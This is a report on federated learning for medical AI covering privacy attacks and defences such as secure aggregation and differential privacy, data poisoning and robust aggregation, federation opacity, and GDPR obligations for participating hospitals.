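These figures describe a worst case, in which the hospitals used no defences and did not check the model they received. The extra layer made the model 1.4% larger, so a hospital that compared it with an agreed version would notice the change.

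The exact-match figures may also be too high. The method includes a step for ordering the tokens, but according to a note on the paper's examples, the attacker gets only an unordered or partly ordered set. Even an unordered set containing a diagnosis and a drug could be harmful if the attacker could link it to a person.

### Working out who was in the training data

Models usually fit the patients they trained on a little better than new ones. In the simplest membership inference attack, the attacker runs the model on someone's record and looks for unusually high confidence. The attacker first trains "shadow models" on data whose membership is known to learn what counts as unusual. *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors* (2026) reviews earlier findings that the risk grows with overfitting and that the standard shadow-model test can substantially underestimate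 the risk.

The harm from revealing that a patient was in the training data depends on the dataset. Everyone in the FeTS training data had a suspected glioblastoma, so membership would reveal a probable brain cancer, whereas membership of a dataset covering all of a hospital's emergency patients would reveal much less.

A server can also use the updates to infer whether a centre trained on a particular scan. In their brain scan study, Raggio and colleagues calculated the gradient that a candidate scan would produce and compared its direction with each centre's update. If the direction matched one centre's update much better than the others, they inferred that the centre had trained on that scan. The AUROC for identifying scans used in training was 0.92 to 0.99.

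The attacker in this test had the original MRI and CT scans, which few real attackers would have. The attack may also have succeeded partly by recognising each centre's scanner, since the method compares centres with each other. Testing it on scans from a single centre, some used in training and some held back, would show how well it identifies individual patients.

### Secure aggregation

In secure aggregation, each pair of hospitals agrees on a secret random number, which one adds to its update and the other subtracts. The numbers cancel when the server adds up the updates, so it can recover only their sum.

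Suppose three hospitals have parameter values of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.9. Each pair agrees on a number, which one hospital adds to its value and the other subtracts. The first and second agree on 5.1, the first and third on −2.3, and the second and third on 7.0. The first sends 0.2 + 5.1 − 2.3 = 3.0, the second sends 0.4 − 5.1 + 7.0 = 2.3, and the third sends 0.9 + 2.3 − 7.0 = −3.8. A hospital's original value cannot be worked out from the number it sends, but the three numbers add up to 1.5, the correct total. For federated averaging, each hospital first multiplies its values by its number of patients.

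When Raggio and colleagues switched on secure aggregation, image quality barely changed and the AUROC of their membership attack fell to between 0.23 and 0.56. They call this near random, which is fair for three of the centres. At the fourth, the AUROC was 0.23, so an attacker who reversed the ranking would score 0.77. That centre had only 15 patients in total, so chance could explain the result.

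Secure aggregation does not remove patients' influence from the sum of the hospitals' updates. If only two hospitals take part, either can subtract its own update from the sum to get the other's. An attacker with the finished model can still try membership inference. A server that had planted an extra layer in the model could also try to extract text from the sum, although combining six hospitals' reports would have much the same effect as a larger batch.

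### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits what anyone can infer from the result itself. A randomised training method M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one patient's data, and for any set of possible results S,

P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε P(M(D′) ∈ S) + δ

The privacy budget, ε, limits how much one patient's data can change the probability of any result. A smaller ε gives stronger protection. A second number, δ, is a small allowance for cases that exceed this limit.

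Suppose an attacker thinks there is a 50% chance that someone's record is in the training data. Ignoring δ, seeing a model trained with ε = 1 can raise that estimate to at most 73%. With ε = 8, the limit is 99.97%. Setting ε to 8 therefore guarantees almost no protection against membership inference, although real attacks may fall far short of the limit.

The usual training method works as follows.

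1. Calculate a separate gradient g_k for each patient k in the batch.
2. Shrink any gradient longer than a chosen limit C to length C, by multiplying it by min(1, C/‖g_k‖).
3. Add the gradients together, then add random noise with standard deviation σC to every parameter's total.
4. Take a training step with the noisy total, and add the privacy cost of that step to a running count.

The clipping in step 2 caps what any patient can contribute, and step 3 adds enough noise to obscure a contribution of that size.

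Differential privacy protects the unit whose contribution is clipped. If a hospital clips each scan's contribution separately, a patient with ten scans has weaker protection than a patient with one. A federation can instead clip each hospital's whole update, but this works badly with few sites. *A Comparative Benchmark of Federated Learning Strategies for Mortality Prediction* (2025) rejects that approach because, with five sites per round, it would give "an unusably large" ε.

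Protection also depends on who adds the noise. If the server adds it after averaging, the finished model has some protection, but the server has already received the updates without noise.

### The cost in accuracy

In *Reconciling AI Performance and Data Reconstruction Resilience for Medical Imaging*, Ziller, Mueller and colleagues (2023) trained models with different privacy budgets on three image collections, then attacked the models. The first two rows of the table give the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 0% for random predictions and 100% for perfect ones.

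| | ε = 1 | ε = 8 | ε = 20 or 32 | ε ≥ 1 billion | No noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiology images (1.3 million) | 65.0% | 68.8% | 70.0% | 70.8% | 71.8% |
| Skin images (10,000) | 15.6% | 37.5% | 42.8% | 52.0% | 51.7% |
| Liver outline, Dice (131 CT scans) | 42.8% | 74.7% | 79.1% | 91.2% | 91.6% |
| Liver tumour outline, Dice (same scans) | 1.0% | 3.0% | 5.6% | 29.7% | 28.4% |
| Images recovered in the attack | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
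| Highest theoretical limit for the strongest attacker | 1.7% | 18% | 74% | 100% | 100% |

At ε = 8, the model trained on 1.3 million images lost 3 percentage points and the skin model lost 14. The CT model could still outline much of the liver but found almost no tumours. The noise reduces performance most when there are few patients in the training data. This is a problem for federated learning, which appeals most to hospitals with few cases.

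Mohammadi, Vejdanihemmat and colleagues (2026), in *Differential privacy for medical deep learning*, reviewed 74 studies and found a similar range. Performance was often acceptable at ε around 10 and often much worse at ε around 1. In one chest X-ray study, AUROC was 0.90 without differential privacy, 0.87 at ε = 7.9 and 0.84 at ε = 0.5. In a study of skin photographs, accuracy fell from 69% to 61% at ε = 10 and to about 43% at ε = 3.

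Differential privacy can reduce accuracy more for small groups of patients than the average suggests. A model tends to fit unusual patients poorly, so their gradients are larger and clipping removes more of their contribution. Noise also hides a pattern shared by 20 patients more easily than one shared by 2,000. Mohammadi and colleagues list only five studies that examined the effect by age, sex or race, and they report that differential privacy can widen the gaps between groups. *Safeguarding biomedical AI* cites accuracy losses of 5% to 10% on complex or imbalanced data, and accuracy sometimes fell faster for the rarer classes. The same review describes a breast cancer model that lost no accuracy at ε of about 1.9, but its data were balanced.

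Noise can also shift a model's decision threshold. In the mortality study, adding differential privacy raised the share of deaths the model caught from 44% to 67%, but lowered the share of alarms that were correct from 22% to 14%. Staff would face about six false alarms for each true one, up from three or four. Part of this change is a different trade-off between missed deaths and false alarms, but the area under the precision–recall curve, which covers all thresholds, also fell from 0.255 to 0.215.

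Noise can disrupt training even when the privacy budget is loose. *Federated Learning for Privacy-Preserving Medical AI* (Hoang, 2025), a master's dissertation, trained models to recognise Alzheimer's disease on MRI scans split among two to four simulated sites. With a fixed amount of noise, training stalled or went backwards even at budgets between 100 and 2,000. Adjusting the noise during training raised accuracy by 5 to 7 percentage points with two sites, to 80.4% at best.

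### How much noise stops reconstruction

The attacker in Ziller and colleagues' experiment could alter the model and the training settings but knew nothing about what the images showed. The attack recovered every image when training used no noise, but adding noise prevented it from recovering any, even when ε was a billion or more and accuracy was almost unaffected. Ziller and colleagues conclude that training on sensitive data without any differential privacy is "negligent".

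The result is a good reason to add at least a little noise, but an ε of a billion guarantees no protection, because the theoretical limit on the strongest attacker's success at that ε is 100%. The noise defeated one powerful attack, and a better one might succeed. The team also counted an image as recovered only if its structural similarity to the original was above 0.8, so a blurrier image that still revealed something about the patient would have counted as a failed attack.

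*Defending against Reconstruction Attacks through Differentially Private Federated Learning* tested federated training on chest X-rays with much stricter privacy budgets. At ε = 10, the loosest budget tested, the recovered images showed no visible part of the originals. To check for information that a person might not see, the study also ran models that could predict a patient's sex from an X-ray on the recovered images. They did no better than chance, with AUROCs of 0.49 and 0.47.

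Experiments like these can measure the risk and accuracy at each privacy budget, but choosing an acceptable combination is "a matter of policy", as *Preserving fairness and diagnostic accuracy in private large-scale AI models* puts it.

### Hiding an update also hides a fault

The FeTS organisers traced the faulty labels at Site 48 by looking at that site's scores and a few of its cases. Another way to limit the damage from a bad site is to take the median of the sites' values for each parameter instead of the average. The server then needs each site's individual values, which secure aggregation hides.

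Raggio and colleagues tested secure aggregation and the median in separate experiments and call them complementary. Each worked against the attack it was meant for, but in their standard forms the two cannot be used together. Differential privacy causes a milder version of the same problem. Its clipping limits how far one bad site can push the model, but its noise makes a small corruption harder to notice.

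Trusted hardware could ease the conflict. A trusted execution environment is a protected area of a processor that runs an agreed program and hides its data even from the computer's owner. Hospitals could send encrypted updates to it, and the program could check each one and release only the combined model. The hospitals would have to trust the chip's manufacturer and the program, and researchers have broken such protections before. Hatamizadeh and colleagues mention this option but do not test it.

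### What a hospital can tell its patients

Patient records stay on a hospital's premises during ordinary federated training, but the hospital cannot rule out that someone could learn something about a patient from the updates or the finished model. Any more specific privacy claim depends on the attacker and the defences.

| Claim | What has to be true |
|---|---|
| The server is unlikely to recover a recognisable scan from our update | The server follows the rules, each update combines many images and several training steps, and the hospital checks that it received the agreed model |
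| The server cannot read our update separately | The federation uses secure aggregation, and the other hospitals do not all collude with the server |
| The finished model reveals little about whether any one patient was in the data | Training uses differential privacy for each patient, with ε close to 1 |

The evidence for the first claim comes mostly from image classifiers and does not cover attackers who have a good generative model. A hospital that trains models on written reports has less reason to trust the claim.

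Small hospitals also need to be more careful, because their updates combine fewer patients. A site like EXAM's smallest, with 24 cases, could reasonably insist on secure aggregation and some added noise before it sends anything. It could also ask the organisers to test a reconstruction attack on the actual network, using public images and the site's batch size and number of training steps.

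## Training data that nobody can inspect: bad contributions and accountability

Keeping records at each hospital helps protect patients' privacy, but it also stops anyone from searching the whole training set for wrong labels, missing groups of patients or tampering. Hatherley, Søgaard and colleagues (2025) call this federation opacity in *Federated learning, ethics, and the double black box problem in medical AI*. Each hospital can examine and correct only its own records, and the developers cannot examine any of them.

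A doctor who uses a deep neural network usually cannot tell why it estimates a woman's five-year risk of breast cancer at 73%. If the network comes from a federation, there is also nobody who can look through the training records to see whether they include women like her. Hatherley and colleagues call the combination of this federation opacity and the network's own opacity a double black box.

The version in the *American Journal of Bioethics*, *Federation Opacity and the Promise of Federated Learning in Healthcare* (2026), focuses on fairness between institutions, accountability and poisoning. It appeared in the August issue with a set of replies.

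### How hidden records could lead to harm

Label quality can vary between hospitals, for example when a first-year trainee labels the images at one and a panel of experts labels them at another. Developers with a pooled dataset could notice that one hospital's labels look odd and correct them. In a federation they cannot see the labels, so mistakes and deliberate changes are more likely to reach the global model, which may then harm patients at every hospital that uses it.

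Fairness is a concern for both hospitals and patients. A hospital with unusual patients may do as much work as its partners but receive a model that suits it less well, while another may contribute careless work and still receive the finished model. The concern for patients is that developers cannot directly check whether the training data include enough people from a minority group.

Suppose one hospital's poor labels cause the model to learn a false association, and doctors elsewhere give patients the wrong treatment as a result. If nobody can trace the fault to that hospital, nobody can hold it responsible or discourage others from being careless. The developers may have to withdraw the model everywhere and redesign it.

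Only some of these difficulties come from federation.

| Difficulty | With pooled records | With federated records |
|---|---|---|
| A doctor cannot see why the model gave a result | Same | Same |
| The records reflect biased care | Same | Same |
| Hospitals measure or label differently | One team can compare all the records | Each hospital sees only its own |
| One hospital's data cause a fault | The team can search for the cause | The hospital has to search, and may not want to |
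| A hospital contributes poor data | The team can inspect what it sent | The organisers see only updates and scores |

*A systematic review of federated learning applications for biomedical data* notes that bias is already hard to find in pooled data and would probably be harder to find if each team saw only its own data. *Toward fairness in artificial intelligence for medical image analysis* makes a similar point about differences between hospitals, which also cause problems in pooled data.

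The iron deficiency study published sample numbers and ferritin levels for each institution, so Hatherley and colleagues go too far when they write in their preprint that studies of federated learning in healthcare "do not – and cannot – provide any information about the data". Organisers could also trace a fault to a hospital by retraining the model without each hospital in turn and seeing when the fault disappears, although Hatherley and colleagues suggest that such tracing may be impossible. With ten hospitals this takes ten more training runs, and it identifies the hospital but not the faulty records.

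### One corrupted centre among four

Poisoning means corrupting a shared model through false data or manipulated updates. A faulty scanner or a scrambled file export could do similar damage by accident.

Raggio and colleagues tested poisoning in their simulated federation, which trained a model to turn brain MRI scans into synthetic CT scans. They blended random noise into the images from one of the four training centres at a time. The table gives the average error for 23 patients at a fifth centre, which took no part in training. The error is in Hounsfield units, the CT scale on which air is −1,000 and water is 0.

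| Corrupted centre | Share of the four centres' patients | Averaging, 10% noise | Median, 10% noise | Averaging, all noise | Median, all noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 107 | 109 | 107 | 109 |
| A | 19% | 111 | 111 | 192 | 115 |
| B | 18% | 104 | 108 | 223 | 111 |
| C | 27% | 119 | 109 | 624 | 124 |
| D | 37% | 121 | 109 | 787 | 131 |

When noise completely replaced the images at one of the two larger centres, averaging produced a useless model. Taking the median instead prevented most of the damage, but the error was still 20% above normal when centre D was corrupted.

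The results at 10% noise are more relevant to practice, because anyone who opened an image made entirely of noise would see the problem. Raggio and colleagues suggest that 10% noise may be hard to tell from ordinary differences between scanners. Using the median still helped when centre C or D was corrupted. Organisers using averaging, however, would see an error of about 120 instead of 107, a rise close to the error's normal variation of about 11 units around its average. Radiotherapy planners use CT values to calculate the dose, and a routine check that the anatomy looks right could miss such an error.

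### How much false data it takes

The number of corrupted hospitals can be a poor guide to the danger. In *Federated Art Chase* (2026), an experiment on non-medical images, the harm from false labels depended on how many of a category's examples were mislabelled. Relabelling circles as "donut" had little effect unless it covered most of the circles. When three corrupted participants relabelled the 64.3% of circles they held, the model mistook 12.6% of new circles for donuts after 50 rounds.

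This is reassuring for common diseases but less so for rare ones. Suppose ten hospitals contribute 10,000 scans, of which 50 show a rare tumour. A specialist centre supplies 800 of the scans, including 35 of the 50 that show the tumour, so it has 8% of the data but 70% of the tumours. If the centre mislabels those 35 scans, most of the model's training examples of that tumour are wrong.

Such differences may partly explain why published results conflict. *From Data Heterogeneity to Convergence* (2026) cites one study in which averaging may have diluted the false labels until they did little harm, but it also reports misclassification rates of up to 56% and a 25% drop in accuracy.

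In a backdoor attack, the model works normally except on images that contain a particular mark, so the usual test scores stay almost unchanged. *Secure yet fragile* tested such attacks on collections of small medical images. With federated averaging, the attack succeeded on up to 99.93% of marked images in one collection and 100% in another. Each hospital could measure a high AUROC on its held-back patients and still miss the fault, because those patients' images don't contain the mark.

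### When the outlier is an honest hospital

Suppose five hospitals send updates of 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.0 and 5.0 for one parameter. The mean is 1.8 and the median is 1.0. If the last hospital had sent 500, the mean would be 100.8 and the median would still be 1.0.

The median is one form of robust aggregation, which limits the effect of extreme updates. A trimmed mean drops the highest and lowest values and averages the other three, giving 1.03. Clipping keeps every hospital's update but limits how far each can shift the result. If values must stay within 0.5 of a reference value of 1.0, the last hospital's 5.0 counts as 1.5 and the mean is 1.1.

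None of these methods shows why the last hospital differs. It may have a software fault, or it may be a children's hospital whose patients need a different value. If it is a children's hospital, using the median produces a model that suits the other four hospitals and takes little account of the children.

*Who Pays for Byzantine Robustness* measured this effect on public medical datasets split by hospital. ("Byzantine" is a computing term for a participant that might send anything, by mistake or on purpose.) In training runs where every hospital was honest, the median gave a Swiss hospital with 30 training patients about half the influence of an equal share, because its updates differed most from the others'. A median weighted by patient numbers gave it none. In a dataset of skin images from six centres, the largest centre had unusual updates, and the unweighted median cut its influence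 by about half.

Robust aggregation gives less weight to participants with unusual data, whereas methods designed to make a model fairer often give them more. In *Can Private Machine Learning Be Fair?*, Rance and Svoboda (2025) found on non-medical data that robust aggregation often made a model's accuracy less even across groups, whether or not training also used a fairness method.

Small federations have fewer defences against bad contributions. Krum, which selects the update closest to its neighbours, needs at least five hospitals to tolerate one bad contributor. Taking the median of the updates can work with four, but not in combination with standard secure aggregation.

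### When the largest hospital goes wrong

When a hospital's contributions are corrupted, training also loses its honest data. *Who Pays for Byzantine Robustness* separates the two effects by comparing each attack to a run that leaves out the same hospital. The table gives results for the skin dataset, in which the largest centre has 53.4% of the training images. Balanced accuracy is the share of cases the model gets right for each diagnosis, averaged across the eight diagnoses, so guessing would score 12.5%.

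| Balanced accuracy | All centres honest | Largest centre absent | Largest centre corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average, weighted by images | 54.8% | 38.9% | 21.3% |
| Median, weighted by images | 48.9% | 37.5% | 12.4% |
| Median, equal weights | 44.3% | 36.8% | 33.0% |
| Clipping, equal weights | 49.4% | 39.0% | 36.1% |

The weighted median is meant to resist attacks, but it did worst because a centre with more than half the weight determines the result. With equal weights, most of the drop came from losing the centre's honest data, and the attack itself accounted for only about 3 to 4 points.

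Such a test is easy to misread, as a heart disease dataset from four hospitals shows. When the hospitals' updates were combined using an equally weighted median, accuracy fell by almost 19 points if Cleveland, which had 41% of the patients, sent corrupted updates. Accuracy fell by just as much when Cleveland was left out. The median had therefore blocked the attack, and the loss came from missing Cleveland's data. Without the second test, a team might have concluded that the median had failed.

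Robust methods can also do worse than averaging. In one attack on the heart dataset, the corrupted updates stayed close to the normal range. The worst-served honest hospital lost 9.5 points of accuracy under the median but almost none under averaging. All these tests used simple models, so the effects may differ in size for the large networks that read scans.

Clipping with equal weights looks like the best default for a small federation. When every centre was honest, it was almost as accurate as an equally weighted average. But equal weighting itself has a drawback, so a hospital should ask for its own results under each method before agreeing to one.

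### What partners can check without sharing records

Hospitals can inspect their own data even if the organisers cannot. In their journal reply, *Does Swarm Learning Solve Federation Opacity?*, Bak, Warnat-Herresthal and colleagues (2026) suggest that partners should agree on quality criteria before training and that each hospital should check its records against them. The criteria could cover how staff label cases, which patients to include and how well those patients represent the population.

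Such checks take clinicians' time, and Hatherley and colleagues point out that hospitals usually cannot send this work to outside contractors if records have to stay on site. Federated averaging also gives more influence to hospitals with more data, so managers may press staff to label more cases instead of labelling them carefully.

Summary statistics allow some comparison of hospitals' data. *Privacy-first health research with federated learning* describes monitoring the distribution of participants' data in real time to spot emerging bias. If one hospital records oxygen saturation as 0.91 and the rest as 91, comparing their averages will reveal the mismatch. But summary statistics can miss swapped labels. If a hospital has 1,000 scans, 100 of them showing cancer, and swaps the labels of 30 cancers and 30 healthy scans, its total is still 100 cancers. Detailed statistics can also expose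 patients, because a table with one person in a cell may identify that person.

Some faults in training data cannot be found by checking each hospital separately. Suppose a cancer centre prints its logo on every scan and nearly all its patients have cancer, while a general hospital uses no logo and few of its patients have cancer. Within either hospital the logo does not distinguish sick patients from healthy ones, so a local check would find nothing wrong. Across the two hospitals the logo predicts cancer very well, and a shared model might learn to rely on it. Someone looking at pooled scans could notice this by chance, but in a federation someone would have to think of asking each hospital how many of its scans carry a logo.

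A federated audit, in which every hospital runs the same test on its own data and reports the result, can help. *Identifying and Mitigating Systematic Bias in Federated Learning for Biomedical Images* describes a network that classifies an image by comparing its parts with typical examples that people can look at. If one of those examples is a logo, staff may notice it. Hospitals can also re-examine the cases where the model and the label disagree most, although the FeTS results suggest that this catches only some errors.

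### What a swarm's ledger can record

Bak and colleagues include developers of swarm learning, and all but one of them take part in a project that uses it. They acknowledge that its blockchain shows who sent an update but not how good the data behind it were. The blockchain also does not determine who should investigate a harm or exclude a hospital, so they want the partners to agree on this before training starts.

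Bak and colleagues are less convincing when they write that swarm learning reduces the risks of poisoning and inference attacks "beyond central and federated approaches". They cite no test of this, and averaging in a swarm gives no more protection against a corrupted update than averaging on a server. They also count it as an advantage that swarm members must agree on a data standard before training, but a server-based federation can require this too, as CURIAL and FeTS did.

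Partners could also use the ledger to measure how much each hospital contributes and so discourage free-riding. Bak and colleagues warn against simply rewarding whoever supplies the most data or computing power. A small clinic may treat patients whom the other hospitals rarely see, and the partners have to decide how much to value that contribution.

### Biases that hospitals share

Some errors in the records come from how patients are tested and treated. Pulse oximeters, the clips that measure blood oxygen through a fingertip, tend to read too high in people with darker skin. Some groups of patients get certain tests less often than others for no clinical reason. Hatherley and colleagues add that Black patients tend to receive weaker pain relief than White patients who report similar pain.

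An oximeter error could affect both the input and the outcome in the training data of a model like EXAM, which uses oxygen saturation to predict the oxygen support that patients receive. If the oximeter reads too high and doctors give less oxygen because of that reading, the outcome score will be too low. The model's prediction would then match the record, so an accuracy test would not expose the error.

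Adding hospitals does not help if they all use similar clips, because averaging keeps an error that every hospital shares. Robust aggregation could also preserve the error, because it reduces the influence of outliers. If four hospitals have the error and a fifth corrects for it, the fifth is the outlier, and its correction could be discounted.

Pooling the records would not remove this bias either. To find it, a hospital has to compare the clip's readings with oxygen levels in arterial blood, separately for patients with lighter and darker skin. It can do this with its own records if they include both measurements and the patient's skin colour or ethnicity.

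Federation still makes problems in the data less likely to be discovered, because somebody has to suspect a problem first and fewer people can see the records. Many outside teams can examine a shared research dataset, but in a federation only each hospital's own staff can examine its records. A nurse, a patient or a social scientist may notice something that a data scientist would miss, and few small hospitals can bring all of them together to study their data.

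### Whose patients shape the model

Viens, Dolatabadi and Kong (2026), in *Whose Federation? Federation Opacity Through a Global Health Lens*, extend the argument to federations that include both rich and poor countries. They ask whose diseases and priorities the model reflects, and which institutions have the staff and money to influence it. They worry that opacity makes such inequalities harder to see and challenge.

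Suppose nine hospitals in rich countries each have 10,000 patients and one in a poorer country has 1,000. If contributions are weighted by patient numbers, the smallest hospital supplies 1.1% of each average. The organisers could easily disclose this part of the inequality by publishing that figure. But patient numbers do not show who chose the disease to study, or whether the smallest hospital can afford to test the model and object if it works badly.

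Equal weights would raise that hospital's share to 10%, but other hospitals might lose accuracy. In the heart disease dataset, switching from weights based on patient numbers to equal weights lowered average accuracy from 74.3% to 70.9% but raised accuracy at the worst-served hospital from 63.0% to 66.6%. Partners could reasonably prefer either result, and they should choose openly rather than leave the decision to the software's default setting.

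### How much opacity governance can remove

Good governance could remove most of the uncertainty about who is in the training data. The partners can publish each hospital's patient numbers, age range, disease frequency and labelling method, combining very small groups to protect privacy. They can also report the model's results separately for each hospital and for each patient group that is large enough.

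Label quality is harder to establish, but an outside auditor could estimate it by visiting each hospital to check a random sample of its cases. If 5% of the labels are wrong, a sample of 100 has a 99% chance of including at least one wrong label. If only 0.5% are wrong, the chance is 39%. Random sampling is therefore likely to detect widespread carelessness but can easily miss a few cases that someone has altered on purpose. The auditor also has to recognise a wrong label, which may take a second expert if the scan is difficult.

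Governance can do much less about skilled manipulation, or about patterns across hospitals that nobody has thought to look for. A pooled dataset has an advantage in those cases, although the same faults can go unnoticed in pooled data for years. If a model could do serious harm and the hospitals can lawfully pool some of their records, they should consider pooling at least a sample for inspection, as the FeTS Challenge did after its test.

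Few federations seem to have strong arrangements of this kind. A review of 39 studies found that the field lacks comprehensive governance frameworks, according to the University of Queensland's *New research reveals critical governance gaps in healthcare's AI revolution* (2025). Federations also need to do more than write rules. *Federated learning's uncomfortable truth* describes three years of building a health data network among nine institutions in five Nordic and Baltic countries. The partners interpreted privacy and risk differently, and coordination was a burden.

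Before training starts, each hospital should agree in writing who may enter its premises and inspect its records if the others suspect a fault, and what happens to the shared model if the hospital refuses access. Disagreements over these terms will be harder to settle once a model has failed. Tracing the fault would not determine who is legally responsible for the device.

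## Permission to use the records: European data law and the Cancer AI Alliance

In an interview paraphrased by Clinical Trials Arena, Sarthak Pati, first author of the 71-site brain tumour study, argued that federated learning keeps datasets outside privacy law because the data never leave their source. They would then not be subject to the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, or to HIPAA, the US law on medical privacy. If that were right, a hospital would need no legal basis to train a model on its patients' records.

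Keeping records on site avoids the rules on transferring them, which saves a good deal of legal work, but the GDPR and HIPAA also govern how a hospital uses records internally. Hauschild and Aleyasin (2026) allow for this in *A Federated Artificial Intelligence Framework for Optimizing Pancreatic Cancer Treatment*, where they present federated learning as a way to use dispersed data "within the GDPR boundaries".

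### Training on site is still processing

The GDPR applies to the "processing" of personal data, which includes storing, consulting and using them, so it covers a hospital that trains a network on its patients' scans. The European Data Protection Supervisor's *TechDispatch on Federated Learning* (2025), written with Spain's data protection agency, confirms that local training needs a valid legal basis, openness towards patients and proper security. The Supervisor oversees the EU's own institutions, and the paper is a technical briefing, not a ruling, but on this point it only restates the law.

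To process health data under the GDPR, a hospital needs both a general legal basis, such as a task in the public interest, and an exception to the regulation's ban on processing such data. The exceptions include explicit consent and scientific research under a law with suitable safeguards. Permission to treat a patient does not automatically cover training a model on her records. An ethics committee's waiver of consent, like those for the breast scans from Aachen and Athens, does not replace either requirement.

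Most legal bases other than consent apply only if the processing is necessary. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national regulators, explains how to judge this for one basis, "legitimate interest", in *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024). An organisation must have a lawful, clearly stated and real interest, must have no less intrusive way to pursue it, and must show that the interests of the people concerned do not override it. Public hospitals usually rely on a different basis, which also has a necessity test.

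Necessity can count in favor of a federation, because hospitals that could train an equally good model without moving any records will struggle to justify pooling them. But a large hospital whose own model is as good as the shared one, as was true of some of the Florida partners, may find it hard to show that it needed to join. It could still argue that smaller partners need the shared model.

The Supervisor's briefing also points out that federated learning reduces what a hospital sends but not how much it processes locally. If a model uses 20 measurements, the hospital should extract only those 20 from the record. It must also write a data protection impact assessment before high-risk processing. In Britain, which has kept its own version of the GDPR, the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit's *Data protection considerations for implementing federated learning* (2024) advises hospitals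 to consider an attacker who sees a single site's update, watches the model change over time, or manipulates it.

### When an update or a model is personal data

Personal data are any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. A list of network parameters looks nothing like a medical record, but the EDPB warns that information about people in the training data may remain "absorbed" in it. For a model to count as anonymous, two things must be very unlikely:

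- that someone could extract personal data about the training patients from the model;
- that someone could obtain such data by querying it, whether on purpose or by accident.

The assessment has to consider "all the means reasonably likely to be used" by the organisation responsible for the model or by anyone else. Regulators decide case by case from the evidence the organisation supplies, so a hospital that calls its model anonymous needs documents to support the claim, such as attack test results. The opinion deliberately leaves out the special rules for health data, so it covers only part of what a hospital has to check.

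The Supervisor's briefing applies the same question to model updates. It suggests that reconstruction will be impossible in most cases, but warns against assuming that updates are anonymous. It recommends that the partners assess the risk when they design the system, and that they examine every model the sites exchange as well as the final one.

Whether a model update counts as personal data could differ between federations, and between hospitals in the same one. CURIAL's logistic regression has 28 parameters, and each hospital trained it on thousands of patients, so it is hard to see how anyone could extract one patient's record. The risk is much greater with a language model trained on radiology reports, or with an update from a site with 24 patients, like EXAM's smallest. It is prudent to treat every update as personal data from the start. This means more paperwork, but the hospitals will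 not have to rewrite their contracts whenever researchers publish a better attack.

### Personal data for one partner and not for another

In September 2025 the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) decided a banking case that also matters for hospitals, *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025), known as EDPS v SRB. After Banco Popular collapsed, the Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU agency for failing banks, invited the bank's former shareholders and creditors to comment on compensation. It passed comments to the consultancy Deloitte with codes in place of names, but had not told the commenters that Deloitte would receive them.

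Kennedys' *What a key CJEU data ruling means for cross-border transfers* reports that the court ruled such coded data are not personal "in all cases and for every person". Their status depends on whether the recipient has realistic means of identifying the people they describe. But the duty to tell people who will receive their data depends on whether the organisation that collected the data can identify them, according to Clifford Chance's *Pseudonymized data after EDPS v SRB* (2025). The agency therefore had to name Deloitte as a recipient even if Deloitte could not identify anyone.

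The court's reasoning should carry over to model updates, although the case did not involve AI and each comment came from one person, whereas an update mixes data from many patients. The regulation the court applied covers EU institutions, but it is closely modelled on the GDPR. If a hospital in Lyon sends its updates to a university abroad and to another hospital in Lyon, the university has no patient records and may have no realistic way to link a reconstructed X-ray to anyone. The other hospital has treated many of the same people and could match the image to its own archive. The same update could then be personal data for that hospital but not for the university. This matters most in a swarm, where partners may receive each other's updates directly.

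The university's inability to identify patients does not excuse the first hospital from informing them. If the update is personal data from the hospital's point of view, the university is a recipient. The hospital probably collected the records years before anyone planned the study, and the GDPR generally requires it to tell patients about a new purpose before the new use begins. The Supervisor's briefing adds that people should be told of any risk that someone could reconstruct their data.

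### Which hospital is responsible

Under the GDPR, the "controller" is whoever decides why and how to process personal data. Organisations that decide this together are joint controllers, whatever their contract calls them. In 2018, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that an organisation can be a joint controller without having access to the data. In 2019, it limited a joint controller's responsibility to the operations whose purpose and means it helps to decide.

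These rulings did not concern federated learning, but they suggest the following roles.

| What the partner does | Likely role |
|---|---|
| Helps choose the disease, patients and model, and trains on its own records | Joint controller for the training |
| Leads the study but never sees a record | Joint controller for the training |
| Runs the server strictly on the hospitals' instructions | Processor, acting for the hospitals |
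| Runs the server and keeps updates to improve its own product | Controller for that use |
| Runs the finished model on its own patients | Controller for that use |

Joint controllers must agree who informs patients and who answers their requests, and must make the main points of that agreement available to patients. A patient can still send a request to any of them. If unlawful processing harms her, each controller involved can be liable for the whole damage unless it proves that it was in no way responsible. A controller that pays in full can then recover the others' shares. A small hospital that joins a large federation should therefore find out how its partners obtained their records.

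If one of 20 hospitals had no legal basis for training, the consequences for any hospital adopting the shared model depend, under the EDPB's opinion, on whether the model still contains personal data. If it does, the adopting hospital should first make an appropriate check that the developers did not obtain that data unlawfully, with more detail where the risk to patients is higher. If the model is truly anonymous, the earlier breach should not affect whether using it is lawful.

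Regulators can respond to a breach with fines, temporary limits or an order to erase unlawfully processed data, according to A&O Shearman's *EDPB publishes opinion on personal data processing relating to AI model development*. The EDPB's opinion also allows regulators to order the model deleted where that would be proportionate, so one hospital's mistake could leave the other 19 without it.

In *Reality Check*, Fröhlich, Funck Hansen and colleagues estimate that legal and ethical approvals for research on health data in Europe can easily take one to two years. Separate agreements on costs, liability and ownership often follow, and each extra partner or country adds to the work.

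### Erasing one patient from a trained model

A patient who consented to training can withdraw that consent and ask the hospital to erase her data. The hospital will usually have to keep her medical record, but it can delete her data from its training file. Federated learning makes this easier because the file has never left the hospital, and the next training round can run without her data.

The rounds already completed are much harder to undo. Her record affected her hospital's update, and therefore the average that every hospital used as its next starting point. Subtracting her hospital's old updates would not remove her influence, because it would remain in the other hospitals' later updates. To remove it exactly, the partners would have to go back to the last version of the model that never used her record and repeat the training from there, which is impossible if one of them has left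 and deleted its data. Faster "machine unlearning" methods adjust the finished model to imitate retraining, but it is harder to prove that they have worked.

Some designs make removal easier. In the Brazilian random forest, each hospital grew its own trees, so a hospital could regrow them and leave the rest unchanged. In an ensemble of five hospitals' models, only one would need retraining.

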